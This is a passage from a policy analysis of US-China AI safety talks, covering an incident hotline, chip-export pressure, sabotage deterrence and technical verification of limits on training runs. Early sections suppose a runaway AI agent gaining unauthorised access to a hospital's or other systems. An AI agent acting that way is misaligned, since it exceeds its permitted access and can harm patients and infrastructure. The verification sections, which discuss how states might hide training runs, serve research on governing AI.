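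American officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the agent only read some files, Triolo's trigger would require a warning but Chan's would not. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says both countries' leaders should quickly hear about any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. A low threshold would produce more warnings to learn from but reveal more about what laboratories are doing, while a high one might leave the line unused for years.

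Finally, someone in Beijing has to receive and check the warning. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said much depends on "who sits at each end", and Triolo thinks the job would need dedicated technical staff. The Americans could report when the agent entered, which internet addresses it used and when the company shut it down. Chinese staff could compare this with the hospital's records. They would have no such records for an accident that stayed inside an American laboratory, so they would have to take that warning largely on trust.

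### What the warnings would reveal

Warnings are better evidence of good faith if they are prompt, accurate and embarrassing to the sender. A government that reports an intrusion before the victim notices gives up the chance to stay silent, which it would no longer have once newspapers had reported the intrusion. The subject matters too. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* notes that the hotline could carry warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world. Admitting that an American company's AI agent had entered a Chinese hospital's systems would be better evidence than passing on news of a criminal group in a third country, because the admission would give Beijing grounds for a public complaint.

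The number of warnings alone is weak evidence of sincerity, because the receiver does not know how many the sender withheld. Beijing could avoid this problem by looking only at incidents it discovers for itself. Suppose Chinese hospitals and banks detect five intrusions by American agents, and Washington had already reported four of them. If a sincere government would report each incident 80 percent of the time and an insincere one 30 percent of the time, a sincere government would be about 14 times as likely to produce this record. If Beijing had previously put the chance of American sincerity at 30 percent, it should raise its estimate to about 86 percent.

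That calculation treats each report as independent evidence, but a careful bluffer could report only the incidents it expected its rival to discover. It also measures only sincerity about warnings. A government that planned to evade a cap on training runs could still report accidents honestly, because it does not want a war over a misunderstanding. Kydd found the same difficulty with small first steps, which a hostile state can take without giving up much. Prompt warnings would at least show that a government knows what its companies are doing, which it would need to know to enforce a cap on them.

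A government could also abuse the channel by ordering an intrusion and then reporting it as an accident. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A denial would not be convincing on its own, because a government that had ordered the attack could issue the same denial. Shutting the agent down at once and handing over its instructions and records would be more convincing, though a government could forge the records.

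### Calls that nobody answers

The United States and China already have hotlines, but calls have gone unanswered during crises. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. American diplomats said that Chinese officials did not return their calls for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China declined, saying that the United States had not created a proper atmosphere. The Center for American Progress, which wants an "AI red phone", acknowledges that hotlines between the two countries have a mixed history.

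Neither episode proves bad faith. In 2001, officials may have had no authority to speak until their leaders had settled on a position. The refusal in 2023 was deliberate, and it suggests that Beijing thought Washington had to earn the conversation. Chinese strategists have long objected that such safety measures make it less risky for American forces to operate close to China. Americans who see a hotline as a neutral safety device may therefore be asking China for a bigger concession than they realise.

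An incident channel could avoid part of this problem because a warning can be useful without a reply. Either side could refuse the conversation the Pentagon wanted in 2023, but a notice about a runaway agent only has to reach someone who will read it. Technical staff who exchanged test messages every week might also keep reading them during a quarrel between ministers. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods if it protected sensitive information well enough. But governments could still order their staff to stop using it.

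### Talks that limit nothing

War on the Rocks concedes that the dialogue and the channel would not restrain AI development in either country and include no verification or enforcement. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* points out that many dangerous uses of frontier AI also have military or intelligence value. Governments have little reason to warn each other about such uses, so the channel would mostly cover accidents that neither side wanted. Preventing those accidents would be worthwhile even if the two countries never agreed on anything else.

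Critics also worry that the talks will replace an agreement. Even War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself, and the Shenzhen summit lends this fear some support. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump's trip produced mostly agreements to keep talking. He did not give details of the "joint guardrails" on AI or say when the two countries would negotiate them.

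Experts who spoke to VOA before the summit set a low standard for success, suggesting that a first exchange about recent incidents and safety practices could show that both governments were serious. A bluffing government could meet that standard by sending a delegation to give a short presentation. It would find it harder to meet deadlines for agreeing on a list of reportable incidents, running a joint drill and requiring its own companies to report accidents. The reporting law would be the most informative of these steps, because it would burden the government's own industry and anyone could read it. However, Washington could still miss its deadline because Congress was deadlocked, even if the president was sincere.

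## The view that pressure makes offers serious

Neither Beijing nor Washington loses much by refusing to send warnings or make parallel promises. Some writers would therefore put pressure on a rival that refuses, instead of trying to work out what it intends. They argue that if rejecting a limit on frontier AI hurt Beijing more than accepting one, Beijing would negotiate seriously however little it trusted Washington. Chinese pressure could work on American leaders in the same way.

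*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that goodwill would be enough. In its model, each of two racing countries may deploy a dangerous AI system even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. If going first is worth −2 to each country and going second −5, both will hurry to deploy. A voluntary pause doesn't change these payoffs, so the paper predicts it would fail and examines ways to change them.

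In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes a similar complaint about Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. He writes that both governments could reasonably fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who inspects military sites and who gains after a slowdown.

### Throttling in exchange for pacing

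In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib apply this reasoning to the September calls for slower development by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. They argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and conclude that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries.

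Their first point is that a threat can achieve only so much. Under pressure, Beijing might accept a common ceiling on training runs, which would let China catch up, but it would have to be desperate to accept a rule that preserved the American lead.

Washington's most obvious way to slow Chinese AI is to restrict advanced chips and the machines that make them. To bargain with these restrictions, Washington might set a public deadline and say what it would restrict after that date and what limit on training runs it would accept for both countries. If Beijing agreed and checks showed that it was complying, Washington would cancel the new restrictions and perhaps relax some old ones. If Beijing later broke the limit, the restrictions would return. McGuire's plan for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) differs because it uses controls to widen the American lead, so accepting a cap would not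 by itself end them.

### When a threat produces compliance

Suppose Beijing can refuse a cap on training runs, sign it and comply, or sign it and cheat. In arbitrary units, an open race is worth 6 to Beijing because it expects to catch up. An honest deal is worth 4, and undetected cheating is worth 8 because its rival would be limiting its own training runs. If inspectors catch Beijing cheating, the deal collapses and the open race resumes. American pressure reduces Beijing's payoff by 5 whenever Washington applies it. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

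| Situation | Refuse | Comply | Cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure, and checks catch 70 percent of cheating | 6 | 4 | 6.6 |
| Pressure unless Beijing seems to comply, and checks catch 10 percent | 1 | 4 | 7.3 |
| Pressure unless Beijing seems to comply, and checks catch 70 percent | 1 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Pressure whatever Beijing does, and checks catch 70 percent | 1 | −1 | 1.6 |

Compliance is Beijing's best choice only when Washington combines conditional pressure with good checks. Without pressure, a government caught cheating just goes back to racing, so it risks little by feigning a deal. Pressure with poor checks makes matters worse by raising the advantage of cheating over refusing from 0.6 to 6.3. A government that might have refused openly to avoid the embarrassment of getting caught now has a strong reason to sign and hide its work.

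More pressure can partly make up for weaker checks. At a pressure of 5, compliance is the best choice once checks catch more than about 57 percent of cheating, and doubling the pressure would lower that threshold to about 33 percent. But if checks caught only 10 percent, the pressure would have to exceed 38, more than six times what Beijing thinks the open race is worth. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney also thinks an agreement needs a large penalty for breaking it, and expects other countries to impose most of it.

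The bottom row shows that if Washington would keep the restrictions anyway, compliance becomes Beijing's worst choice, because Beijing would give up the race and still lose access to chips. An American government that uses pressure to test Chinese sincerity therefore has to promise credibly that it will lift the restrictions if Beijing complies.

Better terms can sometimes replace pressure. If an honest deal were worth 7 to Beijing instead of 4, Beijing would comply without any threat, as long as checks caught 70 percent of cheating. If the deal fixed China in second place and was worth 0, complying would be worse for Beijing than refusing, even under pressure, which supports Goldstein and Salib's first point.

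The table also applies only if Washington can still respond after it catches a violation. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), both countries benefit from mutual restraint, but an agreement holds only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. If a hidden training run had already given Beijing a decisive lead, renewed chip restrictions would come too late. Beijing would face the same problem if an American laboratory cheated.

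### Threats to disable a rival's AI

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher kind of pressure in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run, and could ultimately bomb the data centre. Because data centres are hard to defend, the three believe something like this threat already exists.

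The threat of sabotage is meant to make a bid for dominance futile whatever its motive, so nobody has to decide whether the rival is sincere. But a state's spies still have to tell a rival's bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat would also let states demand transparency through inspections, so that they could rely less on espionage when deciding whether to attack and could spare data centres that only serve consumers.

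Mistaken accusations weaken the incentive to comply. In the third row of the table, compliance would be worth less than cheating if Washington wrongly accused an honest Beijing of cheating and restored the pressure more than 30 percent of the time. Openness makes honesty worth more because it protects an honest government from such mistakes.

It is harder to pair an assurance with sabotage than with a trade restriction. Washington can issue a licence it has withheld, but it cannot undo an attack on a data centre, and Beijing might treat the attack as the start of a war. A state that gave up its most ambitious projects under threat would also want to know that its rival would not use the delay to overtake it. Patell and Guest conclude that it would be very difficult to reassure a rival of the United States that was confident the United States would gain decisive power and use it. They are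 more hopeful about a rival that is unsure, since modest measures might keep its fear below the level at which it would start a preventive war.

### How much leverage chips provide

*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay by Charlie Andrade published by China Focus at the University of California San Diego, examines when economic pressure works. Andrade takes three conditions from the political scientist William Norris. The state applying pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price, and the demand must be small enough for the target to grant.

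Andrade finds that American pressure on China over the past decade met none of these conditions. Several large American chipmakers earned more in China than at home, and China controls about 70 percent of the world's supply of rare earths. Tariffs mostly redirected trade. China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, but total imports kept rising as companies bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan instead. The United States also demanded that China accept lasting American dominance in advanced technology, which China would never do. But much of this evidence concerns ordinary goods, which are much easier to replace than frontier chips.

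The Hudson Institute cites estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. It also says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. On chips alone, China needs the United States far more than the reverse, but Beijing can retaliate elsewhere. In NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Kyle Chan of Brookings says that China can restrict rare earth exports and that the American AI boom relies on many data-centre components from China. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* reports that Chinese retaliation in the 2025 trade war led Trump to back down. That is some evidence that pressure produces serious offers, though in this case the offer came from Washington. Each side could also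 see whether the other had lifted its tariffs and export curbs, whereas a secret training run would be much harder to detect.

It is less clear whether China could do without American chips, because it has bought so few of those it may legally buy. The best of these is Nvidia's H200, which a speaker at a CFR briefing described as six times better than anything then available to China. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) lists the terms Washington introduced in January: a laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, sales to China may not exceed half of sales to American customers, and each shipment carries a 25 percent tariff. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million for 2026, but Beijing indicated that it would approve purchases only in exceptional cases.

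By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but no chips had shipped, according to a Reuters report cited in *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China* on the blog Tech Trenches. The blog also says Beijing told companies to pause their orders and steered them towards Chinese chips. In November, Bessent still saw a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times. He thought China was probably many years behind in building its own chips.

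Chinese companies evidently want American chips, even though they have ordered few. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that they got about two-fifths of their AI compute by renting it abroad before Washington tightened its rules in November. But their government wants them to stop depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. An offer of more H200s would therefore be a weak reward for signing a cap, unless Beijing believed the supply would last.

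Renting compute to Chinese developers may give Washington more leverage than selling them chips. In CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a podcast recorded before the November rule, McGuire says that halting chip exports would take a few years to have its full effect, whereas an American cloud company could shut off a Chinese customer at once. His host, Sebastian Mallaby, replies that the company might not know which customers are Chinese. A government that wanted leverage over a future agreement might therefore prefer to keep Chinese developers on foreign servers, where it could identify and disconnect them. The November rule instead caps how much computing power they can rent, which puts pressure on them now but leaves Washington with less to withhold later.

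Whether Norris's third condition is met depends on what the US government asks for. The Chinese government could hardly agree to permanent inferiority, but a shared limit on training runs would be a smaller demand. Andrade himself thinks AI is better suited to cooperation than to coercion, partly because only about two dozen organisations work at the frontier and both governments could reach them directly.

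### Whether Washington would lift the pressure

Beijing has little reason to expect compliance to bring lasting relief. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told The Wire China (2025) that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking "should not be up for negotiation". A future administration that agreed with him could keep the restrictions even after China accepted a cap. A bill before Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, would force the government to deny licences for chips more powerful than the H200, according to Esposito and Sergi. If it passed, a president could sincerely promise better chips and be unable to deliver them.

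It is also unclear what goal the United States would have to reach before it ended the pressure. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls hearing on a trip to Washington that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could slow down. When she asked how big, no one seemed to have a clear answer. A Chinese official who read her account could conclude that Washington would always find a reason to continue the restrictions.

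Beijing may also doubt that Washington would carry out its threats. In 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, reversed itself in July and agreed in December to allow sales of the better H200. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Trump had won a trade truce in October without offering American chips, and did not seem to have received anything in return for the H200 six weeks later. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) blamed the H200 decision on a fear of disrupting trade. If restrictions tend to disappear, Beijing can wait instead of making concessions. In November the former Biden official Peter Harrell asked in ChinaTalk's *Jensen Returns* whether Trump had made new commitments to Nvidia about export licences. Such commitments would weaken the threat further.

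Washington could make both the threat and the promise clearer by writing them into the same rule. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests tying the quality of exported chips to the quality of the chips China can make itself, so that the limit moves by a known formula. The formula is meant to keep a fixed American advantage, which Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject. Washington could instead tie the limit to compliance, so that each successful inspection would release a set quantity of chips and a refused inspection would stop deliveries. Small shipments would give each side less to lose if the other broke its word.

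The United States could also improve its position by needing a deal less. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not copy and build on American progress. It suggests that American laboratories could slow down somewhat without losing their lead, because Chinese laboratories would have less to follow. If so, Washington could wait for acceptable terms and would have less need to use threats to secure a modest slowdown. A long pause would still require Chinese participation.

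### Fear of containment and the drive for Chinese chips

Pressure may strengthen the Chinese belief that safety talks are a form of containment. In Global Times' *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". A threat to chip supplies would fit his view. Even successful precedents can sound threatening. Mark Beall, who argues in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that Trump has the leverage to get an agreement, mentioned American-Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

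Supporters of pressure can answer that Beijing would not need to trust American motives if the terms also restrained American laboratories and stated exactly when the restrictions would end. This answers the charge that all pressure is containment well, but it depends on terms that Washington has not offered. Washington issued the November chip rule days before a summit and published no limit on training runs that China could accept in exchange for the rule's removal.

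The other objection is that restrictions speed up China's efforts to replace American chips, which would eventually make the threat worthless. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says Biden's controls "turbocharged" these efforts. The Carnegie Endowment replies that China's plans for a domestic supply chain long predate the controls. Both can be right, since the controls may have sped up a policy China would have pursued anyway. In that case, selling chips would slow the policy without ending it, and Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 suggests that even generous sales might not slow it much.

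How soon China could replace American chips matters more for an agreement than who started the effort. In ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, the export-control expert Saif Khan discusses a projection that if foreign sales of chipmaking tools to China stopped now, China would be making about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. If that is right, pressure could remain effective for a decade. The projection depends on other countries stopping sales too, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the essential machines. It also covers only chips, and Mallaby points out that Chinese companies have built good models despite the controls. He thinks a lead of three to six months matters less than how quickly each country puts AI to use. McGuire replies that the controls will hurt more as frontier models need more compute.

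If Washington cut off everything at once, it would have nothing further to threaten. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, argues that trade gives Chinese leaders something to lose from a war, and the same reasoning applies to breaking an AI agreement. To use chips as leverage, a government would have to keep supplying some of them and accept that China would use them to train better models.

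## The view that checking conduct can replace trust

Pressure can penalize cheating only if somebody notices it. Another group of writers, many of them engineers, therefore focuses on detection. They argue that a government need not know why its rival signed an agreement on frontier AI, as long as it would probably discover a violation. A rival that wanted to cheat but knew it would probably be caught would behave much like an honest one.

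### When cheating does not pay

Suppose a government would gain G from cheating undetected and lose L if its rivals caught it, both compared with complying. If the chance of detection is p, its expected gain from cheating is (1 − p) × G and its expected loss is p × L. The expected loss exceeds the expected gain when p is greater than G / (G + L). With a gain of 30 and a loss of 70, that threshold is 30 percent, so checks that miss two violations in three could still deter cheating.

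Several checks together can reach the required detection rate even if none reaches it alone. For example, if two independent checks each catch 20 percent of violations, together they catch 36 percent, because 64 percent escape both (80 percent of 80 percent).

Real checks are often not independent, because they share a blind spot. Suppose both checks work only in declared data centres, where a quarter of violations take place. If each catches 80 percent of the violations there, it catches 20 percent of all violations. Together they catch 96 percent of the violations there, but that is only 24 percent of all violations, which is below the bar. A cheat who knew about the blind spot would always cheat outside the declared data centres, and the checks would then catch nothing. Two checks that each caught 20 percent of all violations, but never the same ones, would together catch 40 percent.

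In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of MIRI relies on a similar condition from cryptography. Cryptographers distinguish a covert adversary, who cheats only if it can stay hidden, from one who attacks openly. An open attacker can keep trying until something works, but a covert one fails if it is caught once. A long violation is therefore risky, since a 5 percent chance of detection each month adds up to about 46 percent over a year if the months are independent.

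False alarms also raise the detection rate needed to deter cheating. If an honest government faces a 10 percent chance of wrongful punishment, it loses 7 on average by complying, so the detection rate must exceed 37 percent. The two checks that together catch 36 percent would no longer be enough.

This arithmetic still depends on private information. Beijing would have to guess how much Washington could gain from a secret training run and how much it feared the penalty. If Washington expected a decisive lead worth 280 instead of 30, the required chance of detection would rise to 80 percent. If the gain stayed at 30 but the penalty fell to 10, it would be 75 percent. Outsiders can estimate these amounts partly from visible facts, such as the size of each country's lead, which is probably easier than judging sincerity. But the estimates would be least reliable for the most powerful systems,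 whose value nobody yet knows.

### Four claims to prove

A rule against undeclared training runs above a set size sounds like a single thing to check. In fact it requires several checks, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, show. Their framework adapts one from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. A government would have to prove four claims:

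- Its declared computing work is what the chips really did.
- That work follows the agreed rules.
- Its declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- It has no large undeclared collections of AI chips.

If all four claims are true, the government cannot have broken the rule on a large scale. But a cheat will exploit whichever claim is hardest to check. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of false declarations but only 10 percent of hidden data centres, a cheat would use a hidden data centre and face about a 10 percent chance of detection. Baker and colleagues note that a cheat could also combine smaller violations, such as by doing half of a run in a declared data centre and half in a hidden one. They suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

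*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI study (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), considers three policy goals: locating AI compute, verifying that known compute is not being used for a large training run, and verifying that tests of a model are authentic. The first two would be enough to check compliance with the rule on undeclared runs. The third matters for agreements that let developers exceed a limit after passing safety tests, because a government could submit a harmless model for testing and deploy a different one.

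The measures below could support one or more of these claims.

| Measure | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring and counting chips | Where large groups of AI chips are and who owns them | Could start now with inspectors; remote checks need more secure chips |
| Data-centre inspection | Declared chips are still in place and nobody has tampered with monitors | Could start now if governments gave access |
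| National technical means | Whether a declaration omits large sites | Already in use |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether staff know of a violation | Needs little preparation; reliability unclear |
| Network monitoring devices | Whether the chips' data traffic fits the declared work | Small pilots |
| Power sensors | Whether chips did work that nobody declared | Laboratory tests |
| Security features in chips | Which code and data a chip used | On sale, but probably not secure against a hostile state |
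| Re-running samples | Whether declared work gives the declared result | Pilot under construction; defences against faked records incomplete |
| Jointly trusted data centre | Whether secret records comply with the rules | Proposed |

### Finding and counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, since developers can spread a training run over several sites. Tracking is easier because few companies make the essential parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory, follow it to a data centre and eventually confirm its destruction. Chips already sold are harder to track. Governments would have to declare them,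 and inspectors would compare the declarations with sales records.

At a data centre, inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to show whether any were removed. They could also check the building's design for hidden rooms, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear facilities. A less intrusive method is to have chips prove their location remotely. A server in a known place sends a signal and times the reply, which cannot travel faster than light. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the device that replied must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could send the reply from another device, so this method needs chips that resist tampering.

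National technical means require no cooperation. Satellites can spot construction and cooling equipment, and intelligence agencies can look for purchases missing from a declaration. Neither method reliably shows what a data centre's chips are computing. A government could also hide a data centre from satellites by building it underwater, but Baker and colleagues note that it might have to hire one of the few companies that know how. Hiring one would give more people a chance to expose the project. Checks can reinforce each other when avoiding one makes another more likely to succeed.

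Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found more in them about controlling known chips than about tracking new ones or finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as smaller clusters become capable of dangerous work.

### Checking what the chips did

The most direct test of a declared training run is to repeat part of it. A developer saves copies of its model as training proceeds. Verifiers pick one at random, apply the declared code and data, and check whether the result approximately matches the next saved copy. If 2 percent of the segments between saved copies are false, and repeating a false segment always exposes it, then checking 100 segments at random has an 87 percent chance of catching at least one. If only 0.1 percent are false, the chance is under 10 percent. Developers might also construct records that pass this test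 without having done the training, so verifiers would need further tests to detect them.

Repeating a developer's declared work can't reveal runs that the developer left out of its records. Verifiers would need another source of evidence, such as network taps, devices that copy or record data passing between computers. Thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly during a large training run, and verifiers could compare samples of that traffic with what the declared work should produce.

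The strongest taps would capture everything that passes between chips, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the surrounding hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a cluster's traffic even if neither government trusts the other's processors, but it does not address undeclared clusters.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic as well as recording it. Engineers could connect 128 chips to each other with fast links and to the outside with a slow one. The slow link could carry chatbot answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in a distributed training run. Inspectors would need to examine the wiring but not the company's code.

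Power sensors provide evidence of a chip's activity without reading its data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current probe to one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detector that had learned only from permitted work (an idle chip or one answering users' requests) flagged anything that looked different. When Kimpson tried to disguise training in five ways, the detector still flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained it. In a continuous test it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

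The detector worked much less well when its sample of permitted work also contained training. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, and the detector then missed every window of one kind of disguised training. False alarms did not increase, so there was no sign of the failure. A dishonest operator could cause this failure by secretly training a model while inspectors calibrated the sensor. Kimpson tested only small models, and did not test an operator who learned how the detector worked and adapted to it.

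*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted in April that no published study had measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training. Kimpson's result begins to fill that gap, but at the same rate, a data centre with 50,000 chips would produce about 5,700 false alarms an hour, which could be a serious problem. Verifiers could respond only when thousands of chips raise alarms together, since a large training run needs many chips at once. Kimpson's experiment could not test this because it used one chip.

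Evidence can also come from the chips themselves. A talk published by the research group FAR.AI, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, describes two existing features. Attestation lets a chip prove that it is genuine and has current security updates. Confidential computing runs agreed code in a sealed part of the chip, so that two parties can test secret data without showing it to each other. Baker and colleagues suggest chips could also sign certificates recording which code and data produced a model. Britain's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to run safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic.

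A hostile state could probably defeat the current versions. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind. They estimate that replacing 4 million insecure AI chips would cost about $120 billion. A government may also distrust the manufacturer. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any.

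Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would add a separate secure processor beside the AI chip. This processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. In some versions, a tamper-proof enclosure would destroy the chip if somebody tried to open the enclosure. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. According to Baker and colleagues, the 2025 version of the proposal puts more weight on network taps, while earlier versions emphasised servers that refuse to run prohibited work. Such servers would enforce an agreement as well as check compliance with it.

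A jointly trusted data centre would analyse the evidence that these other methods collect. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes that the parties build and guard it together. A company could send in encrypted records, computers would test them, and only an agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail", would come out. Finding computers that both governments trust is difficult. Cankaya notes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to make mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with very simple devices. He would instead run the same data on computers supplied by each government and release a result only if the two sets of computers produced the same one.

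### People who might reveal a violation

A secret training run needs staff as well as chips. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as three of their six layers of verification. The other three are security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. Each layer could in principle support all four claims, so a government would not have to depend on any single one.

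Whistleblower programmes could offer rewards, anonymity and regular private meetings with inspectors. Interviewers would look for inconsistencies in what staff said about their work. These methods work better when a violation requires many people. OpenAI's GPT-4 report lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each had an independent 0.2 percent chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 44 percent. With 30 carefully chosen people, it would fall to about 6 percent, and a shared fear of punishment would lower it further. Automation could also reduce how many people know about a training run.

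China and the United States might not gain equally from whistleblower programmes. An American employee who reported a secret government project could face prosecution, and a Chinese employee might have even less protection. Baker and colleagues therefore want staff to have regular contact with inspectors as a safeguard against suppression. A government that intended to cheat could still intimidate staff or their families, so the absence of whistleblowers would be weak evidence of compliance.

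### One rule from declaration to finding

Suppose the agreement bans undeclared training runs above 10^25 FLOP and Chinese verifiers are checking an American data centre. The site has 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 at 40 percent of its top speed. A run at the limit would take about 7 million chip-hours, for example 10,000 chips for 29 days.

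The American company first declares the site, its chips and its work for the quarter. Over 90 days, 50,000 chips provide 108 million chip-hours. The company says it used 85 million to answer users' requests and 18 million for a declared training run, and that the chips were idle for the other 5 million. Inspectors compare the chips with the register and check the cameras and monitoring devices.

Under Cankaya's design, network taps compute hashes of the traffic in and out of the servers. A hash is a short string calculated from data. It does not reveal the data but will almost certainly change if the data change. Both governments receive the same hashes. The company keeps the original traffic and a list of what each part contains.

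The Chinese verifiers then choose hashes at random. The company feeds the matching traffic into a sealed computer room at the site, where American and Chinese computers rebuild the files, repeat the work and compare the results. If the records match the declaration, the Chinese government learns only that the sample passed. If the company cannot produce the traffic, or the traffic does not match the chosen hash, it fails the test.

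The verifiers also need to know whether the site did any work that the records omit. To hide a 7-million-chip-hour run, the company would have to misreport how it used about 6.5 percent of the quarter's capacity, for instance by overstating how long users' requests took. Power sensors might expose this if they were accurate enough, but an error of 10 percent would leave almost 11 million chip-hours in doubt, enough to hide the run. At a site with 20,000 chips, the same error would leave only about 4 million in doubt, so a large data centre needs more accurate checks than a small one.

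A company could also finish a 29-day training run and copy the model to another site before a quarterly audit. Verifiers would therefore need sensors that raise an alarm during the run, even if the detailed checks come later.

An alarm or failed test would not immediately prove a violation, because a device might have malfunctioned or the company might have accidentally misdescribed its work. Cankaya wants the governments to agree beforehand on how to investigate until they can identify either a technical fault or deliberate cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, then moving to a focused investigation, closer monitoring, a temporary pause of the cluster or a partial penalty.

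Even then, finding 7 million chip-hours missing would not show who was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at who reports the violation. If Washington found it first and told Beijing, that would be evidence the company had acted alone. If Washington had the means to notice and stayed silent, it might be complicit. Either kind of violation would break the agreement, but the difference affects what Beijing should conclude about American good faith.

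### Pilots and unfinished work

Two companies, both with an interest in presenting the technology as promising, are trying to turn these ideas into working systems. One, the hardware company Amodo, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a chip's memory has been erased.

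The second company, Lucid Computing, is installing monitors on two servers with eight H100 chips each at a government-funded research institute. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the system will check where the chips are, how they are used and which model they have loaded. The institute will try to defeat it by faking power readings, routing data through hidden channels and physically tampering with the equipment. Lucid cannot review the test plan in advance, and the partners have agreed to publish failures as well as successes. This makes the results more useful than a company's own demonstration.

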